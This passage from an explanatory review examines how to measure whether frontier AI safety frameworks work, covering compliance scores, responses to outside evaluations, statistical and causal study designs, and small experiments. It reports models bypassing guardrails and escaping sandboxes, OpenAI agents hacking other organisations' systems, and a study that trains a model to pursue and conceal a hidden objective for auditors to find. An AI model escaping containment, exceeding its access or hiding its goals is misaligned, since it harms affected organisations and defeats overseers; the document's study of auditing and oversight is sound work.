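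For six of the eight commitments, at least one company scored 100%, and for five of them at least one company scored 0%. So on at least three commitments, one company complied fully while another did nothing visible. This shows that those commitments were feasible but that signing them was not enough to ensure companies acted on them.

Companies that signed early tended to score higher, as did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Promises may gradually change behaviour, with early signatories having had more time to change, or companies already doing these things may equally have been the first to sign. The scores can't show which explanation is right, because they include no measurements from before the signing and no companies that never signed. They also depend on what companies disclose, so a secretive company that tests its models carefully will score badly.

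Developers promised at Seoul in 2024 to publish frontier safety frameworks, and many of them did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. That count can't be divided by the sixteen original signatories to get a compliance rate, because some developers published a framework without having signed at Seoul, as the start-up Magic did in July 2024. Publication is the easy part of the promise, and outsiders have put more work into judging the documents.

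*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* offers seven criteria and 21 more specific indicators for grading these frameworks, and suggests three ways to apply them. Outside researchers could fill in a survey, they could discuss their grades at a workshop and then revise them, or an auditor could get access to confidential information and key staff. Only the auditor could compare a framework's text with what people at the company do. The rubric also needs to be validated. The paper does not grade any companies, and it warns that graders may reach inconsistent scores because many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively.

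*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by staff of the non-profit SaferAI, graded real documents on 65 criteria in four areas. In the table, "best practice" is the score a company would get if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion.

| Area | What it covers | Best practice | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks, and what outsiders learn | 75% | 20% |
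| Risk treatment | Safeguards and the monitoring of them | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting tolerable levels of risk and measurable thresholds | 39% | 17% |

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A hypothetical company that combined the developers' best practices would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, so most developers could improve their documents a great deal by copying each other. The gap is widest in governance, probably because companies in other industries worked out long ago how to appoint a risk officer or run an internal audit. Even so, seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Top scores were lowest in risk analysis, where no developer reached 25% on defining how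 much risk it would tolerate.

These scores are grades for a text, so they don't measure conduct or harm. The assessors also checked only whether a commitment was present and did not rate its quality.

The most useful finding about compliance is that the frameworks' wording often leaves companies free to do as they like. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and a company can hardly violate such a commitment. Several measure risk relative to what competitors have released, so the standard can drop without any change to the text. Some companies have also revised their frameworks to weaken commitments without a clear justification. Vague wording matters more now that California's SB 53 allows fines for large developers that violate their own frameworks, because a vaguer framework is harder to violate.

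Researchers could test whether the grades predict conduct by comparing them with a record of what each company did, but twelve companies is a very small sample. The correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship. Records of conduct are also hard to get. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* grades companies on safety frameworks and five other subjects, including current harms and governance, and surveys them about practices such as whistleblowing, outside testing and the internal use of new models. A survey can reveal practices missing from a company's framework, but it still relies on the company's own answers.

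### Responses to outside findings

Another way to study conduct is to take a problem that someone else has found and see what the developer does about it. Casper, Singh and colleagues did this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a report that Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. They gathered evaluations of frontier models by government institutes, academics and independent testing organisations, then looked for public evidence that the companies had acted on the results.

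| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met criteria for significant risk, which the researchers had set beforehand | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific and proportionate public response | 154 |

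The companies had therefore responded publicly to 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%. Findings that a model is safe, or that concern no particular company, need no fix, so the large drop from 1,120 to 211 does not indicate neglect. The 211 concern dangers that developers' own safety frameworks treat as serious. If those frameworks governed what companies do, we would expect such findings to lead to visible action fairly often.

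The results depend heavily on what counts as a response. Casper and colleagues counted only specific mitigations, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed. A general statement that the company takes safety seriously would not count, nor would a real fix that it never announced.

Companies probably respond to some outside findings without saying so. Attackers can learn where a weakness was from a detailed account of the fix, and lawyers may not want the company to admit that it released a model with a known hazard. The company may also have found the problem first. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, and found that 68% were internal. When a company's own testers and an outside group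 find the same flaw, the company has little reason to credit the outsiders with the repair.

On the other hand, companies like to advertise their safety work, and acknowledging a report takes little effort. Software companies routinely thank outside researchers for reporting security holes, and they do so without explaining how to exploit the holes. It would be odd for AI companies to fix most of these problems but take credit for so few.

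For the true response rate to exceed one half, companies would have to have dealt with at least 65 of the 154 findings (42%) without saying so publicly. Nobody outside the companies can rule that out, so the 86% of findings without a public response is a poor estimate of how often companies ignore outside findings. It is much better evidence that the public can't tell whether they do. Casper and colleagues similarly find limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way that others can attribute and verify.

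Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by repeating the original tests on later versions of the models. If the hazard is still there, the company has not dealt with it effectively, even if it took action privately. If the hazard is gone, the result is harder to interpret because the company may have retrained the model for other reasons. An independent evaluator with access to internal records, as METR had in its reviews of Anthropic, could ask when staff first learned of the problem and why they changed the model.

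The 25 public responses also need checking. A company may credit an outside report for a safeguard it had already planned to build, in which case the report changed only how the company announced it. The safeguard may also fail, which someone would have to test.

Governments did not make up for companies' inaction. Casper and colleagues found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some documented influence on policy, but only one of these involved binding action.

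## Why the effect of a framework is hard to measure

Studies of adoption and compliance record what developers do. To find a framework's effect, a researcher also has to know what the same developers would have done without it. For one developer in one year, the effect is

effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

The effect of a framework is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the outcome with the framework in force, such as the number of harmful incidents, and Y(0) is the outcome for the same developer in the same year without it. If a developer has three incidents under its framework and would otherwise have had five, the effect is −2. Nobody can observe Y(0), the counterfactual outcome, because no developer goes through the same year twice, so researchers have to estimate it from other developers, earlier years or copies of the same model.

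To measure a framework's effect, researchers have to decide what to compare it with. A developer with no published framework might do no safety testing, or it might run the same tests under an unpublished policy. A framework could have a large effect compared with no testing and almost none compared with the unpublished policy.

The argument that nobody can measure a framework's effect rests on five claims, all at least partly true: serious harms are rare, the few developers with frameworks chose to adopt them, frameworks arrive alongside other safety measures, frameworks and models change during any study, and nobody records the outcome. Together, these problems rule out a simple comparison of harm between developers with and without a framework, but narrower tests are still possible.

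### Serious harms are rare

A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that every deployment of a model has the same chance p of causing a serious incident, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no incident in n deployments is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If n deployments pass without an incident, a researcher can rule out, with 95% confidence, only incident rates above about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 deployments without an incident, the researcher can rule out only rates above 1%. If an incident means that someone made a pathogen with the model's help, a rate of 1% would be intolerable. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 takes 30,000 deployments without an incident.

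This bound applies to the developer's record, whatever the reason for it. To credit the framework, a researcher needs a second group of deployments without one, and the usual formula for the size of each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In this formula, n is the number of deployments per group, p₁ is the incident rate without the framework and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the framework has no effect. The 0.84 sets the study's power, the chance of detecting the effect if it is real, at 80%. Each p(1 − p) term measures how much a yes-or-no outcome varies by chance. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so small differences require very large groups.

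| Rate without framework | Rate with framework | Deployments per group | Expected incidents, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 | about 70 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 47,000 | about 70 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | about 470,000 | about 70 |

The last column stays the same because, when a framework halves a low incident rate, the formula simplifies to roughly 47/p₁. The researcher therefore has to wait for about 70 incidents, however rare they are. If the incidents are mass-casualty attacks, no one should let the study continue until that many have happened.

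There are far too few frontier developers for a study of this size. If the twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025 each made 20 deployments a year, they would take about 39 years to make the 9,400 deployments needed for the easiest row of the table. A smaller study would probably miss a real effect, and readers could mistake that result for evidence that frameworks don't work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against basing safety requirements and deployment thresholds on such underpowered studies.

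Less serious incidents are much more common, though. In September 2026, *Scoop* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which frontier models had taken problematic steps, such as bypassing guardrails or escaping a sandbox (a sealed test environment) (Mills, 2026). Most had caused no known real-world harm. In one set of adversarial tests, Claude Opus 5.5 could finish its task only by escaping, and it tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. Detecting a halving of that rate takes about 3,100 runs per group, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of test runs that companies make.

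With so many runs, an engineer can easily compare two versions of a model. They help much less in comparing frameworks, because all of a developer's runs come from the same organisation. Suppose that six developers have a framework and six do not, and that each has made so many runs that its incident rate is known exactly. Their rates will still differ for other reasons, such as their models and their customers. If the standard deviation of those differences is s, detecting the effect with 80% power requires

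(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2s²/6 ≤ (p₁ − p₂)²

A fall from 1% to 0.5% is detectable only if s, the spread between developers, is at most about 0.3 percentage points. Frontier developers probably differ by more than that, in which case no number of extra runs would be enough. The comparison would need more developers or a way to remove the differences between them.

### Adopters are few and choose themselves

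Developers that adopt a framework voluntarily may have been safer to begin with. When a researcher compares them with developers that did not adopt one, the difference in incidents has two parts:

observed difference = average effect on adopters + (average Y(0) of adopters − average Y(0) of non-adopters)

The part in brackets is selection bias, the difference that would have existed if nobody had adopted the framework. Suppose that adopters average two incidents a year and would have had three without the framework, while non-adopters average six. The observed difference is −4, but the framework prevented only one incident a year per adopter. The remaining difference of three exists because the companies that adopted the framework would have had fewer incidents anyway.

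The bias can also make a framework look less effective than it is. The developers with the most dangerous models may adopt frameworks first because they face the most pressure. If they average eight incidents a year with a framework and would have had ten without it, the framework prevents two. But if developers of weaker models without one average two incidents a year, comparing the groups will make the framework seem to cause six.

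A study with few adopters can detect a very large effect but is very unlikely to detect a moderate one. If a researcher randomly assigned the framework to six of twelve developers, and each of those six then had fewer incidents than any of the other six, the probability of that result by chance would be 1 in 924, because there are 924 ways to divide twelve developers into two groups of six.

Self-selection is a problem only when developers choose for themselves whether to use a framework. A company with hundreds of teams could assign a documentation template to half of them at random, and a legislature can decide which companies must follow a rule. Random assignment within a company works badly for a frontier safety framework as a whole, because the policy covers everyone who works on the model. It could work for parts of the framework. For example, a company could randomly choose which releases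 get a second safety review and then count the problems found before release. This would underestimate the review's effect if teams without the review learned from teams that had it.

### Frameworks arrive with other measures

A developer that publishes a framework may also hire a security team, install new filters and come under a new law in the same year. If incidents then fall from ten to six, the framework or any of the other changes could be the cause.

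Holding the other measures constant, which is the usual remedy, can seriously distort the estimate here because the framework may have caused some of those measures. Suppose that two developers install the same filter. The first had planned to install it anyway, so its filter belongs in both Y(0) and Y(1), and the researcher is right to remove its effect from the estimate. The second installed it only because the framework required it, so holding the filter constant would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Public documents rarely show which situation applies, so the researcher would need internal plans from before the framework existed.

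Researchers can separate the effects of a framework's components by testing every combination of them. Two components, such as an outside audit and a board veto, require four groups: neither, each alone, and both. Each additional component doubles the number of groups, so five components require 32, more than there are frontier developers.

However, a legislator deciding whether to require the whole package doesn't need to know which part works. An estimate of the package's overall effect is enough, provided the law would require every measure in it. The effects of individual measures matter more later, when companies complain about the cost and the legislator has to decide what to drop.

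### The framework and the models change during the study

Berman and colleagues point out that experiments usually assume an intervention will stay the same, but developers keep revising responsible-AI tools and the working practices around them. Frontier developers also revise their frameworks, and they release new models in less time than most studies take. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) blames this pace of change for the lack of a stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks.

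A framework that reduces incidents can appear to increase them if the developer changes models over the same period. Suppose a framework halves any model's incident rate, but the developer switches to a model that is four times as likely to cause incidents. The rate rises from 1% to 2%, and a simple before-and-after comparison suggests that the framework doubled it.

Education researchers have faced this problem for decades. As Berman and colleagues note, schools change their policies during a study, pupils move between groups, and teachers go on strike, yet researchers still evaluate new curricula. Researchers in medicine and workplace safety also run trials while practice changes around them. A comparison group solves much of the problem, because an industry-wide improvement in models affects both groups and mostly cancels out. Researchers can also treat the framework as a procedure that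 includes its revisions, just as a school's curriculum includes each year's new textbooks.

Even a sound result may be out of date by the time it is published. This risk depends on what the study tested. A finding that a particular test detects a model's ability to design malware may not apply to the next generation of models. A finding that companies delay more releases when the safety team has a veto should stay relevant longer, because it is mostly about people, who change more slowly than models.

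### Nobody records the outcome

Researchers have proposed many ways to measure AI systems, but hardly any of them measure harm. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures from 257 papers aimed at assessing whether AI systems meet ethical principles. Of these, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% assess its output, and only 25.4% assess how people interact with that output, with some measures falling into more than one category. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had empirically traced a measurement of a single component to harm that users later experienced.

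One measure, the HONEST score, is the proportion of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. A framework could lower this score without helping anyone if users never saw the offensive completions. The score may still be a useful warning sign, but somebody has to show that people suffer less when it falls.

Only 213 of the measures (26.9%) had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave a criterion discussed where to set a threshold. Without a threshold, a researcher can report that a score fell from 0.30 to 0.25 but not whether the system went from unsafe to safe.

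The review covers measures tied to ethical principles in computing papers published up to August 2023. It is good evidence that the measures computer scientists offer developers are not enough to evaluate a framework's effect on harm. It doesn't show that nobody has measured harm from AI, because counts of accidents or lawsuits would mostly appear in other sources.

Laws that require incident reports could provide some of the missing data. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. But the data will depend on what counts as an incident. For example, a study that used only mandatory reports would have missed the episode in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, because the state said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's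 first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

A framework can also change the share of its incidents that a developer notices. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents a year and detects 20% of them. It then adopts a framework that improves its monitoring, and the next year it has 60 incidents and detects half. Recorded incidents rise from 20 to 30, although the true number has fallen by 40%. To avoid this error, someone has to look for incidents in the same way at every developer, before and after adoption. They also have to record the number of runs or users, so that a growing company doesn't seem to be getting more dangerous.

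This is the easiest of the five obstacles to remove. Mills's reporting shows that companies already investigate thousands of incidents, so they could agree on shared definitions and let an outside body keep the records.

### Designs that avoid part of the problem

#### Intermediate outcomes

Researchers can avoid waiting for serious harm by measuring something that should change earlier, such as the number of hazards found before release or the number of releases delayed. In experiments on people, they may have to use indirect measures for ethical reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) explains that researchers cannot justify causing participants real harm, so its experiments measure milder outcomes as an indicator of the risk.

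Measuring an intermediate outcome instead of harm assumes that a change in the first leads to a change in the second, but this may not hold. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) reports that an AI tool on Change.org changed the petitions users wrote without changing what the petitions achieved. A framework could similarly lead to longer risk assessments without altering any releases, so the number of altered releases is a better measure than the assessments.

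#### Staggered deadlines

The Change.org researchers could estimate the tool's effect because users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada received it eleven weeks before users in Australia. This is a natural experiment, in which someone other than the researcher decides who is affected and when. *AI and jobs* (2025) explains that researchers gain realism from natural experiments but give up control.

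A law with different deadlines for different companies would allow the same method, called difference-in-differences:

effect ≈ (change in group A) − (change in group B)

The law already covers the companies in group A and will cover those in group B later. If yearly incidents fall from ten to seven in group A and from ten to nine in group B, the estimated effect is −3 − (−1) = −2 incidents per year. Comparing the changes in the two groups removes changes common to both, as well as permanent differences between them. Liang and colleagues' comparison of model-card downloads does the same.

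The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers can check whether the groups followed the same trend before the law, but not whether they would have continued to. *Beyond Code* (2025) used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT to study software developers, with France and Portugal for comparison, and acknowledges that differences between the countries' users could bias the result. The method also assumes that group B does not act early. A company that expects to be covered next year may well start complying now, which would make the law look less effective than it is.

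This design is poorly suited to state laws on frontier AI, because the same few developers sell across states. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer that makes a model safer because of California's law will probably release the same model in Texas, so Texas can't serve as an unaffected comparison group. Rules for employers or hospitals suit the design better, because many of these organisations operate in only one place.

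Gradual compliance can also hide a framework's effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that told its programmers to double their output with AI, which they started using at different times before and after the order. In the paper's simulated data, each programmer's output jumps when that person starts using AI, but the jumps blur into a gradual rise if the researcher lines everyone up by the date of the order. Lining the programmers up by their own start dates makes the jump visible again. A researcher could likewise line companies up by the date each actually started to comply with its framework, but the companies choose that date, which brings back the self-selection that the legal deadline was supposed to remove.

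#### Size thresholds

Some laws apply only above a certain size. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties. A model just below the line may be almost identical to one just above it. A regression discontinuity design compares outcomes on the two sides:

effect ≈ (expected outcome just above the threshold) − (expected outcome just below it)

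This comparison assumes that nothing else relevant changes at the threshold and that developers cannot precisely control which side they fall on. The second assumption is doubtful for AI. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to get frontier capabilities from a model that stays below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computing power when the model answers. If cautious developers accept the extra duties while others stay just below the threshold, the comparison again measures differences between developers rather than the framework's effect. An unusually large number of models just below the threshold would suggest that this has happened.

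The computing power used to train a model is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Such models would probably make a poor comparison group, because a company that must follow a framework for one large model is likely to use the same staff and procedures for its smaller ones. Even a sound estimate would apply only to models near the threshold, and there may be only a handful of those.

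#### Testing a model before and after safeguards

Engineers can copy a model, unlike a company, and test it with and without its safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) proposes doing this for each frontier model. The test without safeguards estimates what the model could do for an attacker who got past them all, and the test with safeguards shows how often the released version refuses. Because the underlying model is the same, the difference comes very close to Y(1) − Y(0) for the safeguards.

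Bowen and colleagues reviewed what six developers had published about their testing and found that only OpenAI had reported detailed results both with and without safeguards, for its o1 model. Google tested models with safeguards, and Anthropic tested versions that seldom refused. Meta did not make clear which version it had tested for help with weapons, and DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no details of either kind of test.

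In their demonstration on four models from 2024, Bowen and colleagues had no access to the versions without safeguards, so they instead estimated each model's knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused. They then measured how often the models answered 39 open-ended questions that a classifier had labelled unsafe.

| Model | Accuracy on dangerous chemistry | Share of unsafe requests answered |
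|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same level of knowledge, but GPT-4o answered several times as many of the unsafe requests. A test of knowledge alone would have missed this difference. The results are rough because there were only 39 questions, and comparing different models does not measure the effect of any one model's safeguards.

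A true before-and-after test requires a version of the model with no safeguards. Meta described some models as "without guardrails", but they still refused many requests. The test also requires evaluators who can draw out the model's full ability and attacks that resemble real ones. Attackers keep inventing new methods, so Bowen and colleagues treat the results as a lower bound on the harm an attacker could cause.

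The biggest limitation for the present purpose is that the test measures a safeguard and not the framework that requires it. The two are related by a simple formula:

framework's effect through a safeguard ≈ (q₁ − q₀) × d

A framework's effect depends on how well a safeguard works and how much the framework raises the chance that a developer uses it. Suppose that a filter cuts the share of dangerous requests answered from 50% to 10%, a drop of 40 percentage points. If the framework makes the developer certain to install the filter, but there was a 90% chance of that anyway, the framework's effect is one tenth of the filter's, or a drop of 4 percentage points. This assumes that the filter works equally well whatever the reason for installing it. Before-and-after testing can give a good estimate of the filter's effect, but finding the chance that the developer would have installed it anyway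 requires evidence about the developer's intentions.

### Two developers whose records prove little

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was in force in 2026 when the company's agents left a test environment and entered other organisations' systems. The incident refutes any claim that having this framework is enough to prevent such events, but it doesn't show that the framework has no effect. That effect depends on what OpenAI would have done without the framework, which could have been the same, better or much worse.

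The incident is still some evidence that the framework doesn't work, though far from proof. Suppose a researcher starts out giving a 50% chance that a framework works, and that a working framework cuts the yearly chance of such an incident from 20% to 10%. After one incident, the chance that the framework works falls to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or about 33%.

To learn more, the researcher would have to find out where the process failed. OpenAI's staff may not have followed the framework, in which case the incident is evidence about compliance. The framework may not have covered this kind of behaviour, or staff may have followed a relevant rule that was inadequate. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Mills reports that OpenAI responded by pausing training of its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards. Either the framework or the publicity may have led to that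 pause.

The opposite case is a developer that has a framework and no incidents. With the same assumptions as before, one year without an incident raises the chance that the framework works from 50% to only 53%, and it would take about 25 such years to reach 95%. These figures assume that the developer's models can cause an incident. If the models are too weak, Y(1) and Y(0) are both zero, and the clean record is no evidence that the framework works. METR gave limited capability as its main reason for judging the risk from Anthropic's models to be low.

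Testing the models without safeguards can help distinguish the two possibilities. If a model fails at dangerous tasks even then, its filters probably haven't prevented much harm. Bowen and colleagues would test the filters anyway, because the developer may need them for a stronger model later. But someone has to choose the score below which a model counts as lacking the dangerous capability. If the cutoff is 60% accuracy on the chemistry questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro count as lacking it, while o1 and GPT-4o do not. At 80%, all four count as lacking it.

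A framework may have had an effect even if the developer's models are weak. Some frameworks require a developer to stop development when its safeguards are inadequate, so the models may be weak because the framework worked. To find out, a researcher would have to know whether the developer had planned to build a stronger model and, if so, why it didn't.

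## AI studies that measured a framework's effect

A few researchers have tested whether a framework, or a core part of one, does what its creators intended. Most tests were small and lasted between an hour and a week. None measured harm, but several had a comparison group or a known right answer.

### Reading a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, publishes a code of ethics for computing. The code covers all software, but like a statement of AI principles, it works only if people read it and then act differently. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether they do.

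The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code of ethics and saw a short version of the code, with a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations based on real dilemmas, such as whether to copy the company's data onto a personal drive to keep working at home. For each situation, they could choose one of two actions or say they were unsure.

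The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran software that reduced pollution only when it detected an inspection. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 chose to write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

This was a proper test of the code's efficacy, and it found no effect, but it could have missed a modest one. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment would usually have detected a rise from 50% to 76% in the share choosing an action, but not a much smaller one. The control group had also heard that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code's text added to that message. Also, 39 of the professionals already knew that the ACM had a code.

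The participants also answered alone, with nothing at stake, and reported only what they intended to do. A code might help mainly by giving employees grounds to refuse a manager's order, which this kind of questionnaire can't measure. Earlier experiments on codes of ethics in other fields had mixed results.

McNamara and colleagues found one difference in the students' answers, between those who recognised the Volkswagen story and those who didn't. None of the 19 who recognised it said they would write the test-evading software, while 12 of the other 44 said they would. The study didn't randomly assign students to learn the story, so the difference may exist because students who follow such news care more about ethics. A researcher could easily test whether the story itself changes answers by showing it to a random half of a new group.

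### Engineers with and without a datasheet

A datasheet gives an engineer facts about one dataset, so it may be more likely than general principles to change how she uses the data. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested this on 23 machine learning engineers, giving a datasheet to 11 chosen at random.

All 23 engineers worked on the same fictional request from a chain of jewellery shops, which wanted to detect faces on its security cameras and then recognise repeat thieves and "suspicious behavior". Boyd gave them 171 photographs of faces, of which about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared white. She chose this mix because a system trained on it would probably work worse for everyone else. The engineers spent up to about 25 minutes thinking aloud as they planned their approach. Boyd then interviewed them, asking directly about ethical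 or legal issues only at the end.

| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| After the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

If datasheets had no effect, an advantage at least as large as 7 of 11 against 4 of 12 would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The transcripts are better evidence than the totals. Four of the seven engineers raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. Two of them became concerned about privacy when they read that the people in the photographs might not have consented. If those four had found no issues, the groups would have been nearly equal, at 3 of 11 and 4 of 12, although some of them might have noticed a problem later anyway.

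A test of a dataset template's efficacy needs to measure whether engineers make different decisions, not just whether they notice problems. Boyd comes close to this when she reports that four engineers considered replacing the dataset, and that all four had a datasheet. However, she did not set out to compare how often engineers rejected the dataset, and her interview questions prompted many of the engineers' proposals. At least one of the four also had a technical reason for considering a replacement, which was to get images from the shops' own cameras.

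Some conditions favoured the datasheet. Boyd filled it in herself, and it stated that the data was mostly white and male, whereas most developers on Hugging Face write nothing about their models' limitations. But the sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Many people were already thinking about racial bias, which may have helped the engineers without a datasheet and narrowed the gap between the two groups.

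All 12 engineers without a datasheet had named an ethical issue by the end of the interview, but most did so only after Boyd asked about the project's limits or its ethics. Boyd suggests that just asking engineers about ethical issues at work could help a great deal. If one question from a colleague works as well as a long document, the datasheet adds little. An experiment with a third group could have compared the question with the datasheet.

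### Impact assessments and third-party assurance

Later researchers tried longer procedures but made weaker comparisons. One team designed a template of 16 questions that asks computing researchers who might be harmed by their work and how to prevent it. Fifteen research interns at one company used it for a week, spending an average of 81 minutes on it. Thirteen found it easy to understand, and 12 agreed that it had convinced them, or further convinced them, to consider the possible harms of their work.

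The study had no comparison group, and its main results are the interns' own opinions, so it tested the template's usability. All 15 interns said they would recommend the template to other researchers, but eight did not agree that they would use it again themselves. About half thought it was too long.

There were a few signs that the template might change decisions. One intern, who was building technology to assist blind people, had assumed the project could do no harm but planned to change the design after completing the template. The study was too short to show whether that happened.

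An expert the team consulted said that assessments at their organisation improved drastically once researchers learned that their manager and some executives would read them. This effect may matter more than the questions. A company could test for it by giving every team the same template and telling a random half that an executive will read the answers.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype in which outside assessors interview everyone from executives to end-users about each stage of a project. The assessors then use a rubric to grade both the process and its results on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and recommend improvements.

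Much of the support for the prototype is expert opinion. Kim and colleagues gave six specialists in AI assurance, auditing or governance a ten-minute presentation and asked what they thought. Most found the framework comprehensive and expected it to be usable, but none had tried it, so their approval is evidence only of plausibility. One specialist, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

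The rest of the evidence comes from two pilots, in which members of the research team applied the framework themselves and interviewed 11 people. At a large private firm, they learned that leaders had pushed for a document-tagging tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI. The tool's developers had not properly consulted its intended users, and the tool failed. At a public agency testing a tool for allocating housing assistance, a staff member wanted to know how the tool would later affect people but had no way to find out.

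These are serious problems, and the pilots show that outsiders can uncover them by asking. But the assessors learned of them from staff who already knew. They also learned of the tagging tool's problems too late, after the firm had abandoned it. An ordinary discussion of why the project failed might have revealed as much. Kim and colleagues had also used their interviews about the tagging tool to design the rubric, so only the housing pilot tried the rubric on a new case. They collected no data on model performance or other results in either pilot, so they could not properly test the half of the rubric that grades results.

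Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. They say researchers would need to randomly assign organisations to the framework or to their usual practice, help the first group carry out the recommendations, and follow both groups for years to see whose AI systems improved. Eight years after the ACM experiment, they describe research on whether such tools work as at an early stage, with no agreed measures.

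### Searching for a planted fault

Kim and colleagues could not count the problems they missed. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by planting the problem in the model themselves.

Developers often train a language model using scores that a second model, called a reward model, gives its answers. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it. They invented quirks of reward models for it to exploit, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and trained it not to reveal its objective. Four teams of researchers who did not know the objective then tried to work it out.

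The three teams that had access to the model's internal parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth team failed; it could only send the model messages and read its replies. This suggests that outside auditors need more access than an ordinary customer has, although only one team worked under that restriction, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky.

A planted fault makes an audit method testable because the researchers know the right answer. When auditors find nothing wrong with a real model, either there is nothing to find or they have missed it. How much a clean audit should reassure anyone depends on how often the method catches a fault that is there:

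chance of a fault after a clean audit = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)]

Here π is the chance of a fault before the audit, d is the chance that the audit detects an existing fault, and the formula assumes no false alarms. If π is 20% and d is 75%, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault to about 6%. If d is 10%, a clean result lowers it only to about 18%. Nobody knows d for real models, but researchers can estimate it by planting many different faults and counting how many the auditors find.

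Three of the four teams found the fault, but all four examined the same fault in the same model, so their success rate is little evidence of how often such teams would find other faults. The teams also knew there was a fault to find, and real auditors, who wouldn't know this, might give up sooner. A fuller test would include unaltered models, to measure how often auditors report a fault that isn't there.

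The planted fault may also have been unusually easy to find. Marks and colleagues created it partly by adding documents about the invented quirks to the training data, and the three successful teams could search that data. A harmful objective that arose by accident would probably leave no such documents. The game is good evidence that the audit methods can find planted faults of this kind.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

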